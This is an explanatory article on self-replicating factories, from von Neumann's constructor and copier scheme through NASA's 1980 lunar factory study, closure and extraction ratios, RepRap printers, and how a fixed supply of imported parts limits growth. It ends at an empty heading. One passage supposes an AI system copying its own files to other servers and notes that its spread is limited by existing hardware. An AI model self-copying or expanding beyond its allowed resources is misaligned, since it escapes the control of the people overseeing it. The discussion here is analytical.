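# Control and Containment of Self-Replicating, AI-Directed Manufacturing

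## How self-replicating machines are meant to work

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself from materials in its surroundings. The copies can make further copies, so one small machine could in principle grow into a very large industry. Engineers and scientists have proposed such machines for mining the Moon, for industry in deserts and for exploring other stars. A system that copies itself is called a "replicator", whether it is a single machine, a factory or a group of machines working together.

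A self-replicating machine copies itself using matter, energy and sometimes information from outside. The mathematician John Kemeny remarked in 1955 that even human beings could not reproduce if that meant making something out of nothing. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the most detailed early engineering study of the subject, quotes his alternative, that a living thing makes another like itself "out of inert matter surrounding it". Much of the disagreement about self-replicating factories is about how much of the matter, energy and information people would still have to supply.

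### Von Neumann's scheme

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann gave the first rigorous account of machine replication, beginning with lectures in 1948 and 1949. He had to answer the plausible objection that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. A car plant makes cars that cannot build another plant, and a machine tool is usually more complicated than anything it cuts.

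Von Neumann's answer was a machine with four parts, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out as follows:

- a constructor, A, which can build any machine X if it has a description of X, written φ(X);
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, C, which starts the other two in the right order;
- a description of these three devices, φ(A + B + C), stored on something like a tape.

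Replication then takes three steps.

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second copy of the tape.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the second tape to the new machine and releases it.

There are now two copies of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The order of the first two steps does not matter much, and some versions of the scheme build first and copy afterwards. It matters more that the machine uses the tape in two different ways.

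Von Neumann's tape describes only the three devices, not the tape itself. If it had to describe everything the offspring receives, including the tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) describes the same difficulty in a factory, where the instructions are one more item to copy and copying them seems to require further instructions. Von Neumann's design avoids this because the copier duplicates the tape mark by mark without interpreting it, much as a photocopier duplicates a page in any language. The tape therefore serves as instructions when the constructor reads it and as plain data when the copier does. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length, which is how a machine can produce something as complicated as itself.

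A self-replicating machine needs both a constructor and a copier. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains why. A constructor that has its own description but no copier builds another constructor, but the new one has no description and can build nothing until someone supplies one. A copier without a constructor produces only description tapes.

Von Neumann thought that copying a machine directly, part by part, would be harder than building the copy from a description stored on tape. A working machine may react to being probed and change during the inspection, while a tape stays still. A tape is also a single line of marks, whereas a machine's parts connect in every direction. The computer scientist Richard Laing later showed that copying by inspection is possible in theory, for example if an active machine examines a switched-off twin. NASA's team, which included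 Laing, still judged the stored description simpler and recommended it as the main strategy for real machines.

Living cells turned out to work in much the same way, though nobody yet knew the structure of DNA when von Neumann gave his lectures. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to the ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA. Molecules that switch genes on and off act as the controller. The match is imperfect, but cells share a weakness with von Neumann's design, which is that they will follow instructions that don't benefit them. When a virus inserts its own genetic material, the cell builds viruses until it bursts.

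The same scheme can be used to manufacture other products. If the tape also describes another machine D, such as a solar panel or a tractor, the replicator builds a D each time it copies itself.

Von Neumann's proof removed the logical objection to self-replication but addressed almost none of the engineering. He pictured his first replicator floating among an unlimited supply of finished parts: girders, contracting "muscles", devices that weld and cut, and a few logic elements. It would catch a part, identify it and keep it if the instruction tape called for it. He later switched to a more abstract model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states, so that he could treat the problem with mathematical rigour. Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality* that his work left aside fuel and energy and gave the machine no means of maintaining itself.

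### What the surroundings supply

Von Neumann saw that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. If the parts are too large, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". NASA's team illustrated this with a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. A working robot picks up a fuse and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but nearly all the complexity was already in the row. At the opposite extreme, the team imagined a machine that could make its copy out of a hot gas of mixed atoms with no useful order.

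Every real or proposed replicator falls somewhere between these two, including people, who depend on a very rich environment. The team suggested measuring how hard replication is by the length of the shortest program that can do it. It estimated perhaps a million bits for von Neumann's grid machine and no more than about a trillion for a lunar factory that starts from raw soil. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had made a similar point in 1967, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments*. He used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything outside a replicator that it needs to work, and he held that the more complex the frame, the less autonomous the replicator. We therefore need to know what a machine started with to judge a claim that it "copies itself".

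### Forms of replicator

Discussions of self-replication often conflate several different things. Von Neumann's thought experiment concerns a single machine that copies itself. A self-replicating factory divides the work among many machines, such as furnaces and robot arms. None of them can copy itself, but together they can make more of every machine in the factory. Such a factory could grow from a seed, a first set of machines that people build and deliver. It might then keep expanding on one site, or it might build new seeds and send them elsewhere.

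The world's industrial economy also reproduces. It replaces its mines, refineries, machine tools and power stations as they wear out, and builds more. NASA's team treated this as evidence that a set of machines can make every kind of part it contains, at least when people run it, but did not know how small such a set could be. The knowledge of how to rebuild an economy is spread across drawings, software and the skills of millions of workers, rather than stored on a single tape.

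Molecular replicators are much smaller than self-replicating factories. Bacteria are the natural example, and some researchers have proposed artificial machines of similar size or smaller that would assemble copies of themselves from molecules. These machines would need chemicals and energy rather than ore and machine tools, so how fast they could spread and what could stop them would be different than for factories.

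Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, also classify replicators by what they can do. A standard-replicator only copies itself. An evo-replicator can also evolve by natural selection, and a maker-replicator produces other goods as well as copies. A self-replicating factory would be a maker-replicator. Whether it could also evolve depends on its design and how accurately it copies itself.

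Software that copies itself from one computer to another does not build new computers. The worm that Robert Morris released in 1988, for example, spread widely across the early internet by using machines that already existed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes how easy it is to copy a file. This is because the processor, memory and electricity are already in place, so self-copying software closely resembles the robot with the fuse. An AI system that copied its own files to other servers could likewise spread only as far as existing computers allowed. It would become part of a physical replicator only if it directed machines that built more machines.

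### NASA's four phases

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers together for about ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California. One team studied self-replicating factories and proposed, among other things, a four-phase development programme. In each successive phase, the machine would start with less or have to do more.

| Phase | What the machine receives | What it must make |
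|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies for a copy | A copy of itself, which then makes another |
| B | Finished parts for other products too | Copies and useful products |
| C | Metal stock, such as ingots, bars and sheets | The same, including every part |
| D | Raw ore, minerals and soil | The same, including refined metals and process chemicals |

Phase A includes what NASA's team called the Fertility Test. A robot builds a second robot, copies its own program into it and switches it on. The second robot must then build a third, which shows that the first passed on the ability to replicate.

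The difficulty rises unevenly from phase to phase. Phase B adds little more than a larger supply of parts and a longer program. In phase C the system needs machines that make parts, and it must also make the parts of those machines, so each added machine may require another. In phase D the same problem extends to materials, because the system must extract every element, alloy and chemical it uses. The team expected phase C to be much harder than A and B, and phase D to be the hardest. By 1980 several researchers, including the British scientist Lionel Penrose, had built simple devices that replicated in highly specialised surroundings. Penrose used blocks that linked together into copies of a starting pattern. These devices start with finished components, so they reach phase A at best.

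The ladder ranks machines by the materials they receive and assumes that they work without manual labor. Some real machines don't fit it well. For example, a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts does a little of the work of phase C, but it fails phase A because its owner puts the parts together.

### The lunar factory of 1980

NASA's team sketched two factories for the Moon, where human labour would be expensive and dangerous. The first would copy itself as a complete unit. In one plan, each factory builds three others and then switches to making products, which gives 40 factories after three generations. The team thought this design might need gigawatts of power. The second design, which the team worked out in more detail, would start from a 100-ton seed and grow outward. It would need about 1.7 megawatts, roughly the full output of one mid-sized wind turbine.

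The seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and a network of radio beacons guides the mobile robots. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring it to the chemical processing section, which separates the minerals and extracts metals and other elements, largely with hydrofluoric acid. The fabrication section makes electronics, and also casts parts in moulds and finishes them with lasers. Assembly robots then join the parts into machines, and mobile robots install these at the edge of the disc or use them for repairs. A roof of solar cells supplies the power, and a central computer runs the factory.

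The team called its numbers crude and offered the design as a proof of principle. It chose a mass of 100 tons partly because that very roughly matched what four Apollo missions could land. It assumed a replication time of one year, then estimated what equipment could make 100 tons of its own components in that time. This is a working year, which takes two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because the solar roof is in darkness half the time. The power requirement is even less certain. Estimates run from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the chemical processing. The closure problem is the separate question of whether such a factory could make every part it needs.

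The team estimated that a description of the seed and its site would take about 272 billion bits of computer memory, or 34 gigabytes, which fits easily on a present-day phone. The harder requirement was software that could schedule production, inspect the work, order repairs and deal with emergencies without help. No such software existed in 1980, and the team mentioned alternatives in which people would run the factory by remote control from Earth, supervise its computer or live on the site. In "AI-directed" manufacturing, AI systems do this planning, supervision and repair, so the factory no longer has to wait for people.

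## Closure, or whether a factory can make everything it is made of

To copy itself, the lunar factory that NASA's team sketched would have to make every furnace, robot arm, wire and computer chip inside it. Engineers use "closure" to mean how fully a system can supply what its copy needs. A factory with full closure needs only raw materials and energy that it can gather for itself, while one with less closure also needs someone to send it whatever it can't supply.

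*Feasibility*, the part of NASA's study that deals with this problem, distinguishes three kinds of closure:

- matter closure, if the factory can extract, shape and assemble every material and part in a copy;
- energy closure, if it can generate enough power, in a usable form, to do that work;
- information closure, if it can direct all of the work itself.

For energy closure, the factory must make its copy's solar roof, which accounts for 22 of the lunar seed's 100 tons. Information closure would fail if people on Earth steered the robots by radio, even if the factory made all its own parts. An AI could replace those people, but the factory would then have to make the AI's computers. If the AI ran in a data centre on Earth, the instructions would still come from outside.

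Matter closure has received most of the attention. The team's three tests for it were whether the factory can make every kind of part (qualitative closure), whether it can make enough of each (quantitative closure), and whether it can make them fast enough (throughput closure). A factory that can build electric motors, but has copper for only half the motors its copy needs, passes the qualitative test and fails the quantitative one. If it has enough copper but builds 300 motors a year when the copy needs 1,000, it fails on throughput. A throughput failure is the least serious, because the factory could spend more than three years on the copy instead of one, if its machines lasted that long.

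### Whether the list of parts ends

Each machine that a factory adds to make a missing part may require further machines, as in phase C of NASA's programme. According to *Feasibility*, the list of parts the factory must make grows forever if making each kind of part requires more than one new kind on average, and eventually stops growing if the average is below one.

If a factory has 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires 0.5 new kinds on average, the first round adds 500 kinds, the next adds 250, the next adds 125, and the total approaches 2,000. If the average is 0.95, the first round adds 950 kinds, the next adds about 900, and the total approaches 20,000. A list that starts with N kinds grows toward N / (1 − m), where m is the average number of new kinds that each kind requires and is less than 1. If m is 1, every round adds another N kinds and the list never ends.

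The length of the list is very sensitive to m when m is close to one. Raising m from 0.95 to 0.99 would lengthen the list from 20,000 kinds to 100,000. The team had no complete parts list, so it could not calculate m for its own factory. We should also expect m to fall as the list grows, because the first machine tool adds bearings, gears and motors, but the tenth can reuse most of them. Designers can lower m further by using the same few parts everywhere.

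Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA engineering memorandum, argued that the list has to end somewhere. Their reasoning, as *Feasibility* reports it, runs as follows:

1. Imagine taking apart every machine that exists. The heap would contain a finite number of kinds of part, because different machines share the same sorts of shafts, motors and wiring.
2. Making a finite number of kinds of part takes a finite number of operations.
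3. A finite set of machines can therefore make them all.

They also held that there would be fewer operations than kinds of part, because some machines can make several kinds. This seems doubtful, since a single computer chip may go through dozens of different processes, but the set of machines is finite either way.

A finite set of machines can still be enormous. The argument starts from every machine in the world, so it shows only that the world's industry as a whole can make its own machines, which nobody disputed. A 100-ton seed is feasible only if a tiny fraction of that industry can do the same, and the argument does not show how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

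Designers would have to find such a set by trial and error. The team proposed comparing everything the factory needs with everything it can make, adding machines to fill the gaps, and repeating until no gaps remain. Designers would then remove any capacity the factory didn't need. The team considered this procedure workable in theory but cumbersome.

### The extraction ratio

It is easier to put numbers on raw materials than on parts. The team used an "extraction ratio", R, which is the mass of raw material that a factory must process for each unit of mass of finished product. For a single element the formula is:

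R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product's mass, I is its share of the soil's mass, and E is the fraction of the element in the soil that the factory recovers.

Lunar soil, for example, contains only about 14.4 parts per million of copper. If copper makes up 0.1% of the product and the factory recovers 93% of the copper in the soil, then R = 0.001 / (0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 75. The factory has to process about 75 kg of soil for every kilogram of product to get enough copper.

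If a factory can extract all the elements it needs from the same soil, one process after another, its overall ratio is that of the most demanding element. If it has to dig fresh soil for each element, its overall ratio is the sum of the individual ratios. The team assumed that the factory would use the same soil for every element and recover 93% of each.

The team then calculated R for three possible compositions of the factory. Two come from statistics on what American industry consumed. One of these is "demandite", an imaginary material made of the elements people use, apart from fuels, in the proportions they use them. The third is the team's own estimate for the lunar factory. Freitas and Zachary (1981) presented the same results at a conference on space manufacturing.

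| Assumed composition of the factory | Number of elements | R for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| US industrial consumption, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 |
| Demandite, from US consumption in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 |
| The team's lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

The lunar factory does much better because its design leaves out most of the rare elements. A factory with the 84-element composition would have to process about 298,000 tons of soil to make 100 tons of product, while one with the 18-element composition would need only 4,500 tons. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix on the "Lunar Manufacturing Facility", estimates that a factory able to extract all 84 elements would take between 100 and 1,000 years to copy itself.

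For all three compositions, the factory reaches more than 90% closure at an R of 2 to 14. Getting the last few per cent takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95% and import the rest as "vitamin parts".

A figure like 90% is easy to misread because it measures closure by mass, and most of a machine's mass is in common elements such as iron and aluminium. Suppose the factory in the copper example processed only 10 kg of soil per kilogram of product, and copper was the only element in short supply. The factory would get about 13% of the copper it needed, but it would still be more than 99.9% closed by mass. If it used the copper for motor windings, about seven in eight motors in the copy would not work.

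### Eighteen elements

The ratio of 45 is reliable only if a factory can make do with 18 elements. The team began with the elements it thought the structure, furnaces, magnets and electronics would need. It added the chemicals needed to extract those elements, then the chemicals needed to make those chemicals, and so on until there was nothing new to add. The final list had 18 elements, a dozen minerals and 11 further process chemicals.

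Boron shows how one ingredient can require others. The factory needs only about 4 kg of it, to give the silicon in its chips the right electrical properties. But extracting boron takes sulphuric acid, recycling the leftovers takes calcium chloride, and purifying the boron takes chlorine, so all three had to go on the list. The team didn't know exactly which lunar minerals contain boron, so it could not specify the extraction process in detail.

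Lunar soil contains more than enough of most of the 18 elements. The factory could extract more than 100 tons a year of any one of iron, aluminium, silicon, oxygen, magnesium and calcium. The margin for hydrogen is much smaller. At the appendix's assumed R of 40, the factory processes 4,000 tons of soil a year, which contain about 200 kg of hydrogen. The chemical plant would need 190 kg of this for its water, ammonia, acids and other reagents, leaving 10 kg to cover all leaks and spills.

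Even this margin depends on the factory recovering all of the hydrogen in the soil. At the 93% recovery the team assumed in its closure calculation, the factory would get only 186 kg and would run short even without leaks. Raising R to 45 would bring the supply to about 209 kg, so the design would still work, but with little to spare. The team listed other remedies, such as finding soil richer in hydrogen, accepting slower replication or importing a little hydrogen from Earth.

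### The missing parts list

A factory with all the right elements still has to turn them into parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix to the study, says that proving parts closure would mean listing every screw, spring and gasket in the seed, with the number of each, and showing that the factory could make them all within a year. The team thought this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and did not attempt it.

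It argued from general types of part instead. Complicated machines on Earth mostly consist of bolts, shafts, wheels, springs, pipes and similar items, so a factory that can make each type can plausibly make most machines. The team estimated that industry uses about 300 fundamentally different ways of making parts, and chose four for the seed:

- plaster casting, which shapes most of the metal parts;
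- laser machining, which cuts, welds and polishes them;
- vapour deposition, which builds up thin metal sheet for mirrors, solar cells and wire;
- extrusion, which draws molten rock into insulating fibre.

To check throughput, the team assumed that a typical part would weigh 0.1 kg, less than the average part in a car or an aircraft. A 100-ton seed would then contain about a million parts. If a casting robot prepared moulds for 100 parts at a time, it would need to complete 10,000 batches a year. That allows about 52 minutes per batch, or roughly 30 seconds per part. The team thought this was achievable because most parts would have simple shapes or ready-made patterns.

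This is a reasonable check on the casting robot but a poor test of closure, which depends on whether the factory can make its most difficult part, not an average one. The team estimated that the seed has about 1,000 kinds of part by assuming 1,000 copies of each kind and dividing a million parts by 1,000. The estimate is therefore an assumption about how far designers could standardise the parts of machines that nobody had yet designed.

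The team looked more closely at the cutting laser's mirrors, which are difficult to make because they must be very accurate. A factory that relies on lasers must be able to make them. The team suggested that a working laser could finish the mirrors for the next one by sweeping its beam across a rough metal disc. It still said that the question of whether the factory could make and assemble all of the laser's parts "cannot be answered satisfactorily at the present time".

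Electronics is a bigger gap. The parts appendix leaves out chip-making and refers the reader to other work. Its estimates for the chip-making equipment, a mass of about 7 tons and a power demand of perhaps 20 kilowatts, come only from a personal communication. The 1980 case for parts closure was therefore plausible for castings but relied on an unsupported estimate for the components that are hardest to make.

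### Starting below closure

Later studies looked for ways to avoid putting a complete factory into the first seed. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, a 2013 paper by four NASA researchers (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues), proposes starting with machines that cannot copy themselves and expanding the industry until it reaches closure. The first set of equipment would weigh about 7.7 tons and include excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people would operate from Earth.

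This equipment would make a second generation that is worse than the first. Its metals would be crude alloys, so each machine would have to be about 2.5 times as heavy as the original. Later generations would make better materials and more of their own electronics, rising from 90% in the third generation to 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth. By then the industry would have built its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Metzger and colleagues calculate that people would have to land as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years, or 41 tons if the industry grew at full speed.

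The proposal has two advantages over the 1980 design. By 2010 spacecraft had found ice at the Moon's poles that contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, so the hydrogen shortage matters less. The plan also doesn't require every site to make everything. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, much as a few plants supply the world today. Only the lunar industry as a whole would have to achieve closure, which is why Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator".

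But the model does not show that closure is possible. It is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy, numbers of machines and production time, and the researchers set the percentages of locally made electronics as targets. Metzger and colleagues do show that without local chip production, the mass of chips to be launched would grow exponentially with the industry and become unaffordable within a few decades. That is a good reason to want full closure, but it is not evidence that a lunar industry could build a lithography machine. For that, the researchers rely on a forecast that after a couple of decades of progress, robots would build one on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth.

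The model is more informative about throughput. Metzger and colleagues assume that each 3D printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At commercial speeds, each generation might need to run for up to ten years to build the next, and machines would break down in the meantime. They suggest printing moulds and casting the parts, which brings the design back to the casting robot of 1980. If the robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass to be launched would rise to about 83 tons, unless the whole programme slowed down to match.

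### Designing around missing materials

Metzger's team hopes to reach modern electronics step by step, but Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, proposes to do without them. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he argues that a replicator can reach closure only by limiting the variety of its materials, parts and manufacturing processes. He rules out a modern chip plant because it costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes.

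The proposed replacements come mostly from older technology. Vacuum tubes would replace transistors. Simple analogue circuits that imitate networks of neurons would do much of a processor's work, and Ellery's group used a circuit of two artificial neurons to steer a small robot around obstacles. An alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt would replace copper wire. Mirrors or lenses would concentrate sunlight to heat a metal until it gave off electrons, which would supply power without solar cells.

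Ellery treats the electric motor as the critical component, because lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are largely arrangements of motors. Ellery argues that a printer able to make a complete motor, with its controls and sensors, could make almost any machine. In 2016 Ellery's group had not yet printed a working motor or the circuits to control one. An early design with printed plastic parts had too much friction, and a metal version turned only about once a second. The group had printed the steel layers for the core of a conventional motor, but the struts that held the layers together would let unwanted currents flow between them.

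These substitutions eliminate the chip plant but create new shortages. Vacuum tubes need tungsten, and lunar soil contains only about 0.36 parts per million of it, according to NASA's figures. By the formula above, a product that was 0.1% tungsten would need about 3,000 kg of soil per kilogram. Ellery would look for the remains of metallic asteroids that hit the Moon, which may contain tungsten as well as nickel, cobalt and selenium. The factory would probably have to drill for them, and Ellery accepts that suitable deposits may not lie near the surface. Sodium and chlorine would come from Earth as salt, which the factory would recycle, and Ellery sees this dependence as a useful safeguard.

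The two designs also require different elements. NASA's list of 18 elements has no tungsten, nickel, cobalt or selenium, because its team expected to make silicon chips. Ellery's design needs all four because it has no chips. Each list may be sufficient if the design's electronics work, but neither team has built them from lunar materials.

*Lunar Demandite* (Ellery, 2022) applies the same approach to a whole spacecraft. It divides a typical craft by function, for example 25% of the mass for load-bearing structure, 20% for power and 12% for active electronics, and matches each function to materials that the Moon could supply. Aluminium might make up 40 to 50% of the mass. The paper sets aside the impurities that would end up in the metals and the small amounts of other elements that most alloys need. A spacecraft is also easier to build from lunar materials than a factory, because it doesn't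 have to contain the furnaces and machine tools that made it.

*Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports a laboratory process that turns imitation lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. Magnets first concentrate the mineral that contains the aluminium. Two hydrochloric acid treatments then separate it into calcium chloride, silica and alumina, and an electric current in molten salt at 900°C reduces the alumina to metal. The calcium chloride serves as the molten salt, and the silica can become glass or insulation.

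This is better evidence than a calculation because the group processed real material from soil into usable stock. However, it covers only one metal, and the process consumes chlorine, which is scarce. Some of the chlorine in the acid ends up in the calcium chloride, so a lunar factory would have to recover it or import more.

A process can also work and still return too little for what it consumes. Ellery's *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) treats this as a separate design condition, measured by the ratio of physical output to input. It could matter for aluminium, which takes 227 to 342 megajoules per kilogram to make from ore on Earth, against 40 to 75 for steel, according to *Lunar Demandite*. Ellery expects the molten-salt process to need considerably less. If a factory's power equipment delivered less energy over its lifetime than the factory used to build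 and run everything else, the system would shrink even if it could make every part.

### Closure on Earth

Most of these shortages are specific to the Moon. Many copper mines on Earth work ore that contains about 0.5% copper, roughly 350 times the concentration in lunar soil. Making 1 kg of a product that is 0.1% copper therefore takes about 0.2 kg of ore, compared with 75 kg of lunar soil. Less than two tons of water contains the 200 kg of hydrogen that the lunar factory would struggle to collect. The air contains nitrogen, as well as carbon in the form of carbon dioxide.

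On Earth, rich ores of different metals often lie far apart, and ordinary soil is poor in copper, as it is on the Moon. To supply itself, a factory would need several mines and a transport network, and it would have to be able to copy those too. Some manufacturing is also easier on the Moon. Vapour deposition needs a vacuum, which the Moon already has. Plain iron doesn't rust there, so Ellery can leave out the chromium and zinc that protect steel on Earth. A design for the Moon therefore can't simply be reused on Earth with the same short list of elements.

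Existing suppliers matter more than richer ores. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots, with only about 100 supervisory staff. NASA's team called it a giant step towards a self-reproducing machine system, but added that such a plant could replicate only when it could make all its own machines and components. A plant on Earth has little reason to try, because it can usually buy a bearing or a chip for far less than the cost of making one.

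A factory is therefore easier to expand on Earth than on the Moon, but it will probably have much lower closure. A robot plant could double in size every year without making any screws, as long as it could buy them from other companies. The world economy is the system with nearly full closure, and it still needs people. If AI systems and robots took over the human work throughout that economy, it could reproduce itself without anyone inventing a compact seed. A single AI-run factory that lost its suppliers would still have to solve the problems that NASA's team faced in 1980.

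## The parts that replicating machines still have to import

A "vitamin part" is a part that a replicator needs but cannot make, so it has to be imported. The name comes from nutrition, because people need only tiny amounts of vitamins but their bodies can't make most of them. Computer chips are the usual example in a factory, since a few kilograms can control a hundred tons of machinery.

Researchers at a 1980 workshop used the name "Tukey ratio" for a measure of this dependence on imports. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of NASA's study, defines it as the mass of supplies imported in a given period, divided by the total mass of inputs the system needs to replicate itself. The ratio is zero for a factory that gathers everything locally and 100% for a robot that assembles copies of itself from delivered parts, however skilfully it does so.

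The definition is ambiguous about how to count raw material. Suppose a 100-ton factory imports 4 tons of parts for each copy and makes the other 96 tons from soil, digging 10 tons of soil for each ton it makes. The imports are 4% of the finished copy's mass, but only 0.4% of the inputs if we count all 960 tons of soil, most of which becomes waste. The factory depends equally on imports either way, so the percentages below refer to finished mass unless stated otherwise.

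### The estimates from around 1980

NASA's team cites three studies from 1979 and 1980, one by the physicist Gerard O'Neill and colleagues, which concluded that space industry could make 90 to 96% of what it needed on site. The remaining 4 to 10% might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts are light and hard to make, so shipping them from Earth costs less than building the machines to produce them. Some would be imported only because that was cheaper, and the team expected that making them in space might become economical in the longer term.

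These figures are weaker evidence for self-replication than they look, because they apply, as the team notes, to "specific nonreplicating production applications". One of the studies was about manufacturing large structures in space, which consist mostly of simple parts such as beams and panels. A factory also contains machine tools and robots, which have many bearings and electronic parts. We should therefore expect a factory to make a smaller share of its own copy than of a large, simple product.

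A percentage by mass is also a poor measure of how hard the missing parts are to make. NASA's study lists the chip-making equipment in its 100-ton seed at 3 tons in a summary table and 7 tons in *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*. If the chips in one seed weighed 10 kg, they would make up 0.01% of its mass, but the equipment to make them would weigh 300 to 700 times as much as the chips. Both estimates seem optimistic, since a modern chip plant depends on hundreds of outside suppliers for its chemicals, gases and machines.

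Importing chips takes less cargo for the first few hundred factories, because the 7-ton chip plant weighs as much as 700 sets of chips. But if the number of factories doubled every year, starting from one, the total used would pass 700 sets during the tenth year, and the eleventh year alone would require more than 1,000. This is why Metzger's team wanted a growing lunar industry to make its own chips eventually.

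### A printer that makes half of itself

The RepRap project shows how much the percentage of itself that a machine can make depends on what we count. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started it in 2005 to develop a cheap 3D printer that could print most of its own components. In September 2006 a prototype printed a copy of one of its own parts, and the copy replaced the original, which had been made on a commercial printer. In May 2008 a model called Darwin finished making a full set of its own printed parts. People assembled these with bought components into a second printer, which made its first part, a belt tensioner, within a couple of hours.

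About Darwin's parts, 48% were printed, not counting fasteners such as nuts and bolts. Snappy, a later design from 2015, prints 73% of its parts by volume. It replaces belts and nearly all bearings with toothed plastic tracks, and many of its pieces snap together instead of using screws. The owner still has to supply motors, electronics, a glass plate and one ball bearing.

The two percentages are not comparable because one is a share of parts and the other a share of volume. The table also includes simple illustrations of the percentages that other ways of counting might give.

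| What we count | Share the printer makes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, without fasteners | 48% | Darwin |
| Parts, with fasteners | 12% | Darwin, if it had three fasteners for every other part |
| Volume | 73% | Snappy |
| Mass | 47% | Snappy, if its imported parts were three times as dense as its printed ones |
| Value | 17% | A printer with $30 of printed parts and $150 of bought ones |

Measuring the printed share by volume gives a plastic printer a higher percentage than measuring it by mass, because motors contain steel and copper, which are much denser than plastic. A designer can also raise that figure without making the printer less dependent on bought parts. If Snappy's designer doubled the plastic in the frame and changed nothing else, the printed share would rise from 73% to 84%, but the owner would still have to buy the same motors and electronics.

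None of these figures includes the plastic as an import. If the owner buys it, everything in the copy comes from outside and the Tukey ratio is 100%. Some users have built machines that turn milk jugs and shampoo bottles into printing plastic, which would lower the ratio if we counted household waste as a local raw material. The RepRap teams have printed circuit boards, but the printers can't make the chips that go on them.

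A list of the parts the owner has to supply is more informative than any percentage. Snappy's short list includes electric motors and microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip), each of which needs its own specialised factories. Ellery notes that every component in a replicator adds a whole set of manufacturing processes. Snappy's designer found a way to do without most of the bearings rather than print them, but nobody has found an equally simple substitute for the motors and the microcontroller.

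RepRap's history also shows that its spread was limited by people, not printing speed, because someone had to want each new printer, buy the missing components and put it together. Snappy takes about 150 hours to print a set of its plastic parts. With instant assembly, free motors and every printer running nonstop, one printer could become more than 500 million in six months, after 29 doublings. In reality, people had built at least 100 RepRaps by September 2008, about four months after Darwin copied its printed parts. Demand was limited too, and in January 2016 one of the project's commercial arms closed, blaming a crowded market for cheap printers.

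### How a fixed supply limits growth

Suppose a 100-ton factory can build one copy of itself a year, and 4% of each copy's mass is vitamin parts, so each copy needs 4 tons of imports. With unlimited imports, the number of factories doubles every year. If imports are fixed at 4 tons a year, the factories can complete only one copy a year in total, no matter how many there are.

More generally, if S is the yearly supply of vitamin parts, M is the mass of a factory and v is the share of that mass it has to import, then:

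new factories per year ≤ S / (v × M)

The table shows the number of factories under three levels of supply, starting from one.

| Year | Unlimited supply | 40 tons a year | 4 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 7 |
| 8 | 256 | 56 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 | 11 |

An import limit of 40 tons a year has no effect for the first four years. Growth looks exponential until the factories could build more than ten copies a year, and then it becomes linear. An observer who saw only the early years could easily conclude that the factories didn't depend on imports.

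Reducing the share of vitamin parts only postpones the limit. If engineers cut the share from 4% to 0.4%, a supply of 4 tons a year would be enough for ten copies a year, and growth would follow the middle column. This tenfold reduction allows only a little more than three extra doublings. Exponential growth can continue on a fixed supply only if the share falls to zero, or keeps falling as fast as the number of factories rises.

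The table also assumes that vitamin parts last forever. If they all wore out after ten years, each factory would need an average of 0.4 tons of replacements a year. Ten factories would use the whole supply of 4 tons, so the number of factories would stop growing at about ten. Bearings do wear out, so a system that imports them depends on its suppliers even after it stops expanding.

Three other complications matter in practice:

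- **Stockpiles.** A store of 400 tons would be enough for 100 copies at 4 tons each, which yearly doubling would use up in the seventh year. If each copy needed only 10 kg of chips and nothing else, the same store would last until the sixteenth year. Light parts are therefore easier to hoard.
- **Growing suppliers.** A factory that sells its products can pay its suppliers to expand. If the supply of vitamin parts grows by 20% a year, the number of factories can eventually grow by about 20% a year too, but no faster.
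- **Missing items.** Four tons of imports are useless if they contain every bearing and none of the chips. The limit comes from whichever essential part is scarcest, and this may be a tiny fraction of the total.

Even a small share of imported parts can severely limit growth, but only if the supply is fixed and the factories can't find a substitute or build up a large stock.

### Laboratory machines that copy themselves

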